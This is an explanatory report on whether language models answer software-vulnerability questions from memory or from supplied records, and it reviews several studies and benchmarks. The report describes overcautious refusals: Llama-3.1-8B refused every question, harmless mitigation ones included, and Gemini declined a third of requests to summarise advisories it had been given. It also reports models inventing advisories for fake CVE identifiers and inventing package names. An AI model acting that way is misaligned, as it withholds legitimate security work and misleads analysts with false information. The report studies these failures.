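# Do language models answer vulnerability questions from memory or from supplied text?

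## What is the difference between answering from memory and answering from supplied text?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. When someone asks it about a software vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use to break a product's security), the model can answer from memory, using information it learned in training, or from supplied text, using a document that comes with the question and contains the answer. The difference matters to security analysts because memory goes out of date and a supplied document can be the wrong one. It also matters to anyone who measures models, because a score of 90% on a test of recall is evidence of a different ability than the same score on a test of reading.

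### Parameters, prompts and training cutoffs

Memorised knowledge is information that a model holds in its parameters and can use without finding it in the question. The parameters are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. During training, a program runs passages through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold much of what the passages contained, but not as a list of documents that anyone could search. Whatever the model learned about one product's flaw is spread across numbers that the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and everything else.

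The prompt is the text that the model receives when it is used. It includes the question, any instructions, and any supplied context, meaning documents that a person or a search system has added. Processing a prompt does not change the model's parameters. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025), a study of vulnerability answers, describes the steps. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer recomputes every vector based on the tokens before it, and the last layer converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. A sentence in the prompt can therefore make an answer far more probable, but only while that sentence is in the prompt.

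No model answers from supplied text alone, because it must use its trained parameters to interpret that text. For example, a model can use a description of a flaw only if it has already learned what the technical terms mean.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data should contain little or nothing. *ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2023 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and December 2023 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both small and old models by the standards of late 2026. These dates are approximate. The last months before a cutoff tend to be thinly covered because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A developer may also add newer material in later rounds of training. Still, a model with a 2023 cutoff should contain nothing specific about a flaw that became known in mid-2024.

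The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system looks for relevant documents and puts what it finds in the prompt before the model answers. ProveRAG, for instance, retrieves the public database page for a vulnerability, then the page for its type of flaw, then the linked references. The model summarises each one before it writes an answer. However, the search may fetch a page that is irrelevant or about a different flaw.

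### Closed-book and open-book tests

In a closed-book test, the model gets the question but no source text or search tool. In an open-book test, it also gets a text that contains the answer or evidence for it. The terms come from school examinations. Question-answering systems of the 2010s typically searched a collection such as Wikipedia and extracted the answer from what they found. In 2020, three Google researchers, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer, tested how much knowledge a model called T5 held in its parameters by giving it only the question. They called this task closed-book question answering.

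The ProveRAG experiments use one prompt template to test answering from memory and answering from supplied text. Fayyazi and colleagues instruct the model to act as a cybersecurity expert, give it a block of relevant information, and ask how an attacker could use a given vulnerability and how to mitigate it. For comparison, they delete the block and leave the questions unchanged.

A closed-book test rules out reading, but a model taking an open-book test can still answer from memory, without using the document, if it learned the answer in training.

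### What a vulnerability record contains

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is a public catalogue that has given disclosed flaws their own identifiers since 1999. A board sets the CVE Program's direction, and the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains its infrastructure. CVE Numbering Authorities, which are organisations permitted to assign identifiers and publish records, write most of the entries. They include software makers, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams.

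The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require a CVE record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in English prose, and link to at least one public reference other than the record itself. This version lets an authority temporarily leave the type open if it cannot yet determine it.

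The example here is CVE-2024-5756, a typical record about a plugin for the website software WordPress that manages newsletters and their subscribers. The security company Wordfence wrote the record and published it on 21 June 2024. According to the description reproduced in GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, all versions of the plugin up to and including 5.7.23 have an SQL injection flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker's input becomes part of the query.

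The description comes with two labels. One is the type of flaw, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public hierarchy of software weaknesses. Here it is CWE-89 (SQL injection), which falls under CWE-74, a broader entry for injection flaws. An answer of CWE-74 would therefore be imprecise but not quite false, and test designers have to decide how to mark it.

The other label is a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data set of published records, the score reflects factors such as attack complexity and the privileges required, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. CVE-2024-5756 scores 9.8. A short string of codes beside the number records the judgments behind it, which are that an attack can be made over a network, has low complexity and needs no account or action by a user,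 and that the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. A model could memorise the score or calculate it from those judgments with the published formula.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, collects CVE records and adds information to many of them. For the example, NVD staff entered CWE-89 independently of Wordfence and listed the affected versions as those before 5.7.24, where Wordfence lists those up to 5.7.23. The severity score in the NVD entry is Wordfence's. NIST used to try to analyse every record. It enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025 but still fell behind, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has prioritised records that meet certain criteria and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. A test author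 who takes "official" answers from the NVD is therefore relying on the judgment of different people in different years, and many recent records will have no NVD analysis.

### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the CWE type of CVE-2024-5756, and it outputs the correct answer, CWE-89. At least four processes could have produced that answer.

The model could be recalling the specific record. In that case, its training data included the record or a copy of it, and its parameters now link the identifier to SQL injection, so the identifier alone is enough to prompt the answer. The identifier consists of a year and a serial number, which give no hint about the product or the flaw. If a model reliably gives the right type for bare identifiers, across many different types, that is hard to explain without recall. gpt-4o-mini should not be able to recall this record, because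 the ProveRAG study describes its data as ending in October 2023.

Inference from general security knowledge needs a little more detail in the question. If the question mentions a WordPress newsletter plugin with a critical flaw that requires no login, a well-trained model can infer that such plugins accept input from strangers and keep subscribers in a database. SQL injection is then a strong candidate, even if the model has not learned this record. Knowledge of the specific plugin also helps. Wordfence's *Icegram Express* (2024) dates an earlier record of SQL injection in the same product, up to version 5.7.14, to 15 April 2024. A model that had learned about the April flaw could guess the June one correctly, which would combine recall of one vulnerability with inference about another.

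Answering from supplied text is easier when the text states the answer directly. A model given the full record can copy "CWE-89" from a labelled field. If it has only the prose description, it finds the words "SQL Injection" but must recall the number from its memory of the CWE list. The second task therefore partly tests memory, and a model can fail it despite understanding the text perfectly, because it doesn't remember the number.

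Finally, a model may answer correctly because of the question's format. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and badly chosen options raise the odds. For example, if three of the options are memory-management errors typical of C programs, a model can eliminate all three when the question mentions a WordPress plugin. Free-form questions help less, but a few CWE types, including SQL injection, account for a large share of all records, so a model that guesses a common type will often be right.

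A little arithmetic shows why the score on a test cannot sort these routes out. Let *k* be the share of questions that a model answers from recall, and *g* its rate of success on the rest. Its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

If the model guesses at random among four options when recall fails, its chance of being right, *g*, is 0.25, and a score of 70% implies that it recalled 60% of the answers. If general knowledge lets it eliminate two of the options, *g* rises to 0.5, and the same score implies recall of only 40%. The usual correction for guessing assumes the lower value of *g*, so it will often overstate what the model remembers on security questions, where product names and severity levels reveal a lot about the answer.

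Asking a model how it arrived at its answer doesn't help much, because the explanation is also generated text. A model that recalled "CWE-89" from memory can still produce a fluent chain of reasoning that leads to it. Researchers have to compare answers instead. They keep the question fixed, change the model's training data or the supplied text, and check whether the answer changes.

### Memorisation, learned facts and contamination

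The word "memorised" can refer to verbatim memorisation or to learned facts, which behave differently. In verbatim memorisation, a model reproduces training text word for word. When a model has learned a fact, such as that a certain plugin had an SQL injection flaw, it can state that fact in any phrasing or in another language. Tests of vulnerability knowledge mostly target learned facts, but verbatim output is useful evidence because a model that reproduces a record word for word was very probably trained on its text.

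*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, reviews research on what causes memorisation. Repetition is a major cause. Models retrained without duplicate passages reproduced less of their training data. One study in the survey found that the number of facts a model can hold grows linearly with its size, while further passes over the same data bring diminishing gains. This suggests that a large model would recall famous vulnerabilities, which thousands of pages discuss, much better than obscure ones. But even an obscure record can have copies. The description of CVE-2024-5756 appears with the same wording in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5756* (2024) and in CERT.dk's *GHSA-grp4-qf6x-8325*, an advisory under another identifier, and the NVD entry adds a Spanish translation.

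The survey also describes 2024 work by Shilov and colleagues on what they call mosaic memory, in which a model assembles a memory from passages that overlap only in part, not just from exact copies. Vulnerability records contain many such passages because the organisations that write them use templates. Wordfence's April and June descriptions of the newsletter plugin both cite "insufficient escaping on the user supplied parameter" as the cause and continue in nearly the same words.

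This weakens the adversarial compression ratio, an otherwise sensible test of memorisation that the survey also covers. The test counts a text as memorised if a much shorter prompt makes the model produce it. But a prompt containing just "CVE-2024-5756" and the plugin's name might well draw out most of the description from a model that had read only neighbouring entries. A correct version number would be better evidence of memorisation, since the template does not supply it.

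Fayyazi and colleagues, who developed the LEA method, argue that models' responses about CVE identifiers come from general patterns more than from direct memory of the records. Their main tests used three models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Larger models can store more facts, so the claim may not hold for models much larger than these.

Contamination is a separate concept. It means that test items, their answers or close variants appear in a model's training data. The same document can invalidate one test and be harmless for another, depending on what each test measures. A test of which vulnerabilities a model has learned about should detect whether the model has been trained on a given CVE record. But if the test measures whether a model can classify an unfamiliar flaw from its description, that record gives away the answer, because it contains both the description and the label. A leaked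 copy of the test's own questions and answer key would invalidate either kind of test. Security tests are especially exposed because many take their questions directly from public records. How much leaks raise scores varies and has to be measured.

### Why vulnerabilities are a useful test case

Few other subjects offer as many small, separate, dated facts as vulnerabilities do. Fayyazi and colleagues put the catalogue at more than 300,000 vulnerabilities in late 2025. Monthly counts from Epoch AI add up to about 48,000 records for 2025 and about 109,000 for 2026 up to 5 December, which takes the total past 400,000. More than 100,000 records therefore cannot have been in the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025. Researchers can compare the model's answers about records from before and after the cutoff, a method known as a temporal split.

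CVE Program rules require a public reference to exist before the record appears or at the same moment, so information about a flaw can circulate before its official date. Wordfence reserved the identifier CVE-2024-5756 on 7 June 2024, disclosed the flaw on 20 June and published the record the next day, so the gap in this case is negligible. But if a software maker discusses a bug openly for months before anyone requests an identifier, a model may already have learned about a vulnerability that counts as new by its official date.

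Records can also change after publication, because numbering authorities can correct, merge, split or withdraw them, or mark them as disputed. On 8 April 2026 Wordfence revised NVD's *CVE-2024-6172*, another record for the newsletter plugin, to add that a differently numbered entry appears to be a duplicate. Researchers can use such revisions to distinguish memory from supplied text. A model that gives the superseded version of a record is very likely drawing on its training. If the current version is newer than the training cutoff, a model can give it only by reading it in the prompt or guessing correctly. An answer marked wrong may also be an accurate memory of what the record used to contain.

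The main complication is that similar flaws recur, and the same record is an example. CVE-2024-6172 reached the NVD on 2 July 2024, eleven days after CVE-2024-5756. Its original description matches the earlier one except that the last affected version is 5.7.25 instead of 5.7.23. A model whose training data ended on 30 June 2024 could not have been trained on the later record. But if given the plugin's name, it could still name the type of flaw correctly from its memory of the earlier record.

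## What changes when a model gets the vulnerability record instead of only its identifier?

A model that gets only a CVE identifier, which contains no information about the flaw, must recall the record, decline to answer or make something up. When the prompt also contains the record, the model can read the answer there. Supplying the text makes a very large difference for vulnerabilities from after the model's training cutoff. In the ProveRAG experiments, it raised the share of accurate answers to one question from 11% to 99%. Such a gap is hard to interpret because its size also depends on how the researchers score vague answers, refusals and "I don't know".

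### Questions with only an identifier

Between April and June 2024, Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE identifiers and 100 invented ones, and asked it to write a security advisory for each (*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, 2025). An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, names the affected product and usually recommends a fix. ChatGPT produced a plausible advisory for 96% of the real identifiers and 97% of the invented ones, and flagged none of the invented identifiers as false. Of the plausible advisories for real identifiers, 95% were totally different from the true advisory.

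The researchers also call the plausible advisories "reliable", but by this they mean only that the text is believable. An advisory could count as reliable even if its product, type of flaw and fix were all wrong. One person did all the rating, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have found the same advisories convincing.

That matters less for the main finding, which is that ChatGPT's advisories were about equally believable whether or not the vulnerability existed. If ChatGPT had recalled many of the real records, its advisories for those identifiers would have matched them more often. Only about five of the 96 resembled the real record at all, and some of those could be luck, because a few types of flaw account for so many records. ChatGPT also gave no warnings for the 100 invented identifiers, but with a sample that small, the true warning rate could still be as high as about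 3%.

Most CVE identifiers belong to obscure vulnerabilities, so ChatGPT may still have learned the records of famous ones despite this result. Abdullah and colleagues do not state which version of ChatGPT they tested, and OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, in the middle of the test period, so it is unclear which model produced the answers.

Training helps explain why a model would describe a flaw that does not exist. In training text, a description very often follows a CVE identifier, while a statement that the identifier is false hardly ever does. A description is therefore the most probable continuation, and the standard wording of real records makes a convincing one easy to generate. The request also implies that a vulnerability exists. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), which lists fabricated CVE records among the ways models fail, describes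 a similar effect in code review. Ullah and colleagues found in 2024 that models given harmless code still produced vulnerability reports.

Fabricated identifiers are also a nuisance outside experiments. In *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, the security blogger Jericho (2025) complains that companies running vulnerability databases have begun to use AI and that such tools invent CVE identifiers. The post is an opinion piece and gives little indication of how often this happens.

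A model without a search tool has difficulty telling real identifiers from invented ones. An identifier it does not remember may be invented, but it may also belong to an obscure record or one from after the training cutoff. Some identifiers are real but not yet public, because numbering authorities reserve them in advance. The best answer from memory is therefore usually that the model does not recognise the identifier, and a test with invented identifiers mainly measures whether the model says so. Only a lookup in the CVE catalogue can settle whether the identifier exists.

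### From an advisory back to its identifier

Abdullah and colleagues also tried the reverse task, giving ChatGPT the text of real advisories and asking for the matching CVE identifiers. It succeeded 94% of the time. This looks like strong evidence of memory, since a model can't infer a serial number from a description.

However, the text given to ChatGPT may have included the identifier. The researchers show the advisory record they extracted, which has a field for the CVE identifier, but they do not specify which fields they pasted into ChatGPT. If they pasted the whole record, ChatGPT only had to copy the answer. Even without that field, an advisory's title can contain the identifier, and so can its links, because web addresses for vulnerability pages usually include it.

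Web access is another possible explanation, but the researchers do not say whether ChatGPT had it. The first task's results suggest that it was not searching, since a search for a real identifier would normally have found the true record. But it could have searched in only some conversations.

The two results are also difficult to reconcile if both come from memory. A model needs the same learned link between a number and a flaw whether it is describing the flaw from its identifier or naming the identifier from a description, and ChatGPT rarely showed that link in the first task. Some difference would be natural because a description contains better cues than a bare number, such as the product's name and version. But those cues can't easily explain a rise from about 5% to 94%, particularly when some descriptions are nearly identical, as with the two newsletter plugin records of 2024. Copying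 from the prompt would explain the result much more simply, but the paper leaves the question open.

One way to rule out copying is to remove every identifier from the text. *HackerSignal* (2026) masked every CVE identifier in 1,964 posts from hacker communities that cite a CVE record, then tested how well search systems could find the right record for each post among 340,536 NVD descriptions. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which scores each search as 1 divided by the rank of the right record (1 for first place, 1/2 for second) and averages the scores. The best system reached 0.078, about what it would get if the right record always came thirteenth.

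The systems in *HackerSignal* search a collection instead of answering from memory. The posts rarely repeat an advisory's wording, and about 30% of them are mostly in Cyrillic script. The results therefore do not show how ChatGPT would have done on masked advisories. On queries from more structured sources, the best score was 0.711, and the errors there are relevant to Abdullah's reverse task. Some descriptions were so generic that they matched several records of the same type, and some queries used an informal name such as Log4Shell where the NVD entry has only the formal identifier. Sometimes no reader could identify the record from the description alone.

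### The same statements with and without the record

A paired test asks the same questions in two conditions and changes only the supplied text. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) includes such a pair among its six tests for models that advise on the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. The seven models it tested are now old, but the design is still a useful example because the two halves of the pair use different marking rules.

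In the first half, called KCV, a model gets the full CVE record as a structured data file, followed by a statement about the vulnerability. It must output T for true, F for false, or X for "don't know", and only the correct choice between T and F counts as right. In the second half, called VOOD, the model gets the same statement and choices but no record, and only X counts as right. An output of F is therefore an error even when the statement is false.

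The researchers used GPT-4o to write 466 statements for each test from 2024 CVE records, and people trained in computer security checked them. One statement is that CVE-2024-0011 allows an attacker to run arbitrary code on the affected system. According to the record, the flaw affects only the browser of a user who clicks on a malicious link, so the right answer is F in KCV and X in VOOD. All seven models had stated training cutoffs before 2024.

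| Model | Training data up to | With the record (KCV): correct | Without it (VOOD): "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | December 2023 | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemini-Pro 1.5 | November 2023 | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Llama3-70B | December 2023 | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | March 2023 | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | September 2021 | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 78.3% | 8.4% |
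| Mistral-7B | September 2021 | 64.2% | 57.1% |

The difference between a model's KCV and VOOD scores does not measure how much the record helped, because VOOD gives credit for admitting ignorance, not for a correct T or F. ChatGPT-4 usually answered correctly with the record and usually admitted ignorance without it, so its nearly equal scores do not mean that the record made no difference. Without the record, ChatGPT-3.5 answered T or F for about 427 of the 466 statements. Some of those guesses must have been correct, but the VOOD score does not count them, so the test provides no closed-book accuracy to compare with KCV.

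The KCV scores are also less impressive than they look, because a blind guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. If a model guesses whenever it fails to understand the record, a score of 87.6% means it understood about 75% of the cases, and a score of 64.2% means it understood about 28%. The real figures may differ a little, because answering X also counts as an error in KCV. Still, the task is not trivial for people, since fourteen security researchers and professionals averaged 68% on a small sample of the questions.

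Some of the mistakes were misreadings. All seven models accepted a statement that one flaw came from the handling of "values" in a data format, although the supplied record refers to "keys". Asking for a detailed explanation raised accuracy slightly, by a relative 2.5% for ChatGPT-4 and 4.4% for Llama3-70B.

Without the record, models erred mostly by agreeing with false statements, whereas a larger share of their errors with the record came from rejecting true ones. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that models without the record may be applying what they learned about older vulnerabilities to new ones. A general tendency to agree would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations are hard to separate because an identifier-only statement contains no other information.

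Using a supplied record and admitting ignorance without one are quite different abilities. Llama3-70B was slightly better than Llama3-8B at using the record, but much worse at answering X ("I don't know") when the record was missing. VOOD, the test without the record, had the weakest correlation with the others among the six tests. A high score with the record is therefore not a reliable way to predict how a model will respond without it.

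Two of the other four tests in SECURE consist of 2,036 closed-book multiple-choice questions about attack techniques and CWE types, on which the models scored between 78% and 90%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 84% right on CWE types, even though it almost never admitted ignorance about new CVE records. This general material changes slowly and appears widely in training data, and having four options makes guessing easier.

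A fifth test supplies technical details from 1,000 advisories by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and asks for a one-sentence summary of the risk. The sixth supplies the codes for a vulnerability's severity and asks for the CVSS score. ChatGPT-4, the best model, was off by an average of 0.81 points on the 10-point scale, and the worst was off by 1.82. One sample item has the same codes as CVE-2024-5756 and the same answer, 9.8. To answer, a model must either know the formula, which the prompt does not include, or remember the score for that combination of codes, but it does not have to recall a specific vulnerability.

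Bhusal and colleagues also gave Llama3-8B a search system that split documents into short passages and retrieved the closest matches. The model's accuracy on KCV fell from 82.8% to 60.5%. They think the search often retrieved irrelevant passages and missed the important ones. The benefit in a paired test comes from having the right record, which a working system must first find.

### Retrieval for vulnerabilities after the cutoff

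The ProveRAG study asks for longer answers and gives credit for correct ones with or without supplied text. Fayyazi and colleagues selected 482 critical vulnerabilities (CVSS score of at least 9.0) that became public between January and 25 July 2024 and were linked to a CWE entry. Their main model, gpt-4o-mini, has a 2023 cutoff. It answered the attack and mitigation questions for each vulnerability, first with only the identifier and then with various kinds of supplied text.

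The same model graded each answer against the NVD record and the CWE page. It marked an answer as accurate, unsupported (containing something that was wrong or not in the evidence) or incomplete (omitting something in the evidence).

| Supplied text | Attack question: accurate | Mitigation question: accurate | Mitigation: unsupported | Mitigation: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (11%) | 29 (6%) | 335 | 118 |
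| Passages from the NVD page | 481 (99%) | 139 (29%) | 49 | 294 |
| Passages from NVD and CWE | 476 (99%) | 262 (54%) | 58 | 162 |
| Passages from NVD, CWE and linked pages | 472 (98%) | 227 (47%) | 54 | 201 |
| Summaries of NVD, CWE and linked pages | 476 (99%) | 379 (79%) | 68 | 35 |

The NVD page alone was enough for nearly all the attack questions because it describes the flaw. It was much less useful for mitigation, which it often barely covers. Most of the answers that failed with only the NVD page were incomplete, partly because the grader compared them with a CWE page that the model had not received. Adding the CWE page nearly doubled the number of accurate mitigation answers. Adding the linked pages as raw passages then made the results worse, while adding summaries of the same pages made them much better. The effect of supplied text therefore depends on whether it answers the question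 and how easy that answer is to find.

The summarising system scored 95% and 80% when the grader also received the linked pages as evidence. The highest reported scores, 99% and 97%, come from a version that added the Aqua vulnerability database as a source, which has sections on both topics for each flaw. The researchers also gave Aqua's text to the grader, so these scores reflect a change in both the supplied text and the grading evidence.

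A model that grades its own answers may favour its own phrasing or repeat a misreading. Here the model compared each answer with the pages used to write it, which tests whether the answer stays close to its source more than whether the advice would work. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes marked largely correct answers as unsupported or incomplete, especially when the evidence was long. They measured how similar the answers were to the evidence, but similar wording is weak proof that the grader's verdict was right.

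The main result would probably hold with a better grader. The grader had the NVD and CWE text, so it did not need to recall the information that the answering model lacked. For the attack question, it would also have had to misgrade hundreds of answers to create a gap of 88 percentage points.

The number of "hallucinations" is less trustworthy, because the marking scheme has no separate category for vague answers. Of the 482 identifier-only answers to the attack question, 400 count as unsupported, but the totals don't show how many of those were inventions. In the example that the researchers print, gpt-4o-mini wrote only that CVE-2024-0338 lets attackers exploit a flaw in the system and perhaps gain unauthorised access or alter data. That answer is too vague to be useful and would fit a great many vulnerabilities, which is a different failure from naming the wrong product.

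Refusals can also distort the baseline, as they did for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Without supplied text, the model refused all 482 questions, saying it could not provide information on how to exploit vulnerabilities. These were safety refusals, so its score of zero doesn't measure what it remembered. Because each prompt contained both questions, the harmless one about mitigation went unanswered too. With supplied text, the model refused only 40 times and answered accurately in 69% of cases for the attack question and 74% for mitigation. The rise from zero therefore reflects both the benefit of reading the text and fewer refusals. Fayyazi and colleagues count refusals separately, so readers can see that change.

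### What the gap measures

Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the record. Let *r* be the share of the remaining questions that it answers correctly once it has the record. If the record never spoils an answer that was already right, its open-book score is

*b* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*,

and the gap between the two conditions is

*b* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*r*.

The gap is thus the share of questions the model could not answer before, 1 − *a*, multiplied by how well it uses the text, *r*. A small gap can mean that the model already knew most of the answers or that it uses the text poorly. Dividing the gap by 1 − *a* gives *r*, which distinguishes the two cases. In the ProveRAG results with summaries, *r* is about 99% for the attack question and 77% for mitigation.

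*r* covers more than reading comprehension. When a question gives only an identifier, adding the record also tells the model which product and type of flaw the question is about. The model can then use general security knowledge that it already had but could not apply to a bare number. For example, a good answer about mitigation might combine the name of the flaw from the record with standard advice from memory. The gap measures the total effect of the added text and cannot separate these contributions.

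*CTIARENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests stronger models on questions that need no subjective grading. In one of its nine tasks, models answer 100 questions by naming the CWE type behind a CVE record. The ten models' average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances wrong answers against missed ones, was 0.10 with no supplied text, 0.67 with an ordinary search and 0.97 with a search that first translates the query into the vocabulary of the target database. Even GPT-5, released in 2025, scored only 0.15 without text, but 0.99 with the best search.

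| Model | No supplied text | Ordinary search | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.73 from the adapted search and GPT-4o gained 0.90, but their final scores were almost level. GPT-4o gained more because it scored lower without the text, so its larger gain doesn't show that it used the text better. When nearly every model approaches a perfect score with the text, the gain mostly measures how well each did without it.

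It is not certain what the models received in the first condition. The sample question in the original paper gives only an identifier, CVE-2025-52988, but a later version, renamed CTIConnect, describes the input as a vulnerability description. The score of 0.10 fits the identifier-only reading better. It would be surprisingly low for models that had the description, since many descriptions name the type of flaw. The figures for ordinary search are also uncertain, because an appendix reports 0.97 and 1.00 for the older and newer halves of this task, higher than any model's score in the main table.

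Another task shows how an answer key can widen the gap. It names a CWE type and asks for a CVE record that is an example of it. Many records usually qualify, but the sample answer contains only one. A model that named a different valid example from memory would presumably get no credit, while a search system could lead it to the expected one. The average score rose from 0.02 without text to 0.94 with the adapted search, but it is unclear how much of that gain reflects better knowledge of vulnerabilities.

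Cheng and colleagues also examined how models used the text they were given in 100 selected cases from across the tasks. When the search had found correct evidence, the strong models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 89%, and the weak ones, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4, scored 61%. These scores measure reading more directly because they leave out cases where the search failed.

Supplied text can also make answers worse, contrary to the formula's assumption. When GPT-5 had to match behaviour described in a blog post to a catalogue of attack techniques, an ordinary search lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.74 because irrelevant catalogue entries ended up in its answers. In their LEA experiments, Fayyazi and colleagues found that models also often accept a record for a different vulnerability. The average gap is a net figure, so it can hide answers that the text made worse.

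### Scoring "I don't know"

A closed-book test, which gives the model only the identifier, should report separate shares for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. If two models each answer 10% of the questions correctly, but one gives false answers to the rest while the other admits that it does not know, they have the same accuracy, but an analyst would be much safer with the second. Safety refusals belong in a fourth category, since a model can refuse to discuss a vulnerability that it remembers. It can also refuse when it has the text. In SECURE's risk-summary test, Google's system declined 319 of 1,000 requests to Gemini-Pro even though the prompts contained the advisory details.

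Ordinary accuracy gives a model no reason to admit ignorance, since a guess might be right and "I don't know" never is. Examiners have long dealt with this by deducting marks for wrong answers. If *c* is the share of correct answers, *w* the share of wrong ones and *λ* the penalty for an error, the score is

*c* − *λw*.

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of *λ*, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering is therefore better only when *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 1, the model needs a more than 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3 it needs more than 75%. The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong mitigation for a critical flaw could leave a system open to attack, whereas a wrong guess about a CWE label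 might waste a minute of an analyst's time.

VOOD, by contrast, gives credit only for abstaining. This is reasonable for records that a model cannot have learned, but a model that answered X to every question would get a perfect score. The KCV half would detect such a model, because there X counts as an error, but it would not detect one that outputs X whenever the prompt contains an identifier and no record. ChatGPT-4's 87.9% could come from recognising which vulnerabilities it had not learned about, from general caution about bare identifiers, or from the "2024" in each identifier. To distinguish these explanations, a test would also need older, well-known records that the model should be able to recall.

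A model's stated confidence helps somewhat in deciding when it should abstain. Bhusal and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B for the probability that each of their answers about CWE types was correct, and answers given with lower confidence were less accurate. But ChatGPT-4 gave consistently higher probabilities than Llama3-70B, so using the same cut-off for both would make them abstain at different rates for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. The questions were about general flaw types, on which both models did well, and it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for identifiers the models have not seen before.

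### Have newer models improved?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Abdullah's experiment with 2026 models. The results from 2024 therefore should not be assumed to hold for current models, which may be much more willing to admit that they do not recognise an identifier. Researchers studying CVE questions have been slow to adopt newer models. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), which compares answers with and without retrieval, used gpt-4o-mini, Mistral and Llama 3 in its main comparison. It measures answer accuracy in both conditions, but faithfulness to the supplied text only with retrieval.

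Studies of a related problem suggest some improvement in newer models. Models that write software sometimes recommend packages (ready-made components) that do not exist. Like an invented CVE identifier, a false package name looks normal and is easy to check against an official list. Spracklen and colleagues found earlier that commercial models invented 5.2% of package names and open ones 21.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated their method on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with 199,845 prompts. Overall rates were significantly lower, but the models still invented some names.

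Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* reports a similar fall in made-up versions when models recommend which version of a package to use. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up roughly one in four of the versions they recommended. The best newer model Sonatype tested without access to outside data made up about one in 16. Sonatype sells tools for managing software components, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside data.

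Over the same period, however, the share of recommendations to keep the current version rose from about 17% to about 33%. Much of the fall in invented versions thus came from greater caution, and Sonatype found little sign that the models had better information about the available versions. Unlike an answer of "I don't know", advice to keep the current version is still a recommendation, and a developer who follows it will leave any known vulnerability in that version unfixed.

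## Which source does a model follow when both are available, and how is this measured?

When a model remembers a vulnerability and also receives its record, it can give the same correct answer from either source, so comparing scores with and without the record does not reveal which one it used. Researchers therefore create a knowledge conflict, in which the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, and the answer shows which source it followed. Most of these tests use trivia or news. In tests published in 2026, leading models usually followed the contradicting text, even on questions they could answer correctly without it, though changing the instructions could reverse this. The main study of vulnerabilities instead uses LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA), which analyses the words of a finished answer.

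### Altering the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues set out the basic method in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They collected questions whose answers are names, dates or numbers, along with passages that contain the answers. A program then replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with another item, usually of the same type. For example, in a passage which states that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model is relying on memory if it still answers "Germany" and on the passage if it answers "Taiwan".

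The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. Let *o* be the number of these for which the model still gives the original answer after the change, and *t* the number for which it gives the substitute from the text. The memorisation ratio is

*M* = *o* / (*o* + *t*).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages. With the altered ones, it gives the original answer 24 times, the substitute 56 times and something else 20 times. Its memorisation ratio is 24 / (24 + 56), or 30%. The 20 other answers don't count. A model that gave 6 original answers, 14 substitutes and 80 others would also have a ratio of 30%, although it gave neither the original answer nor the substitute four times as often.

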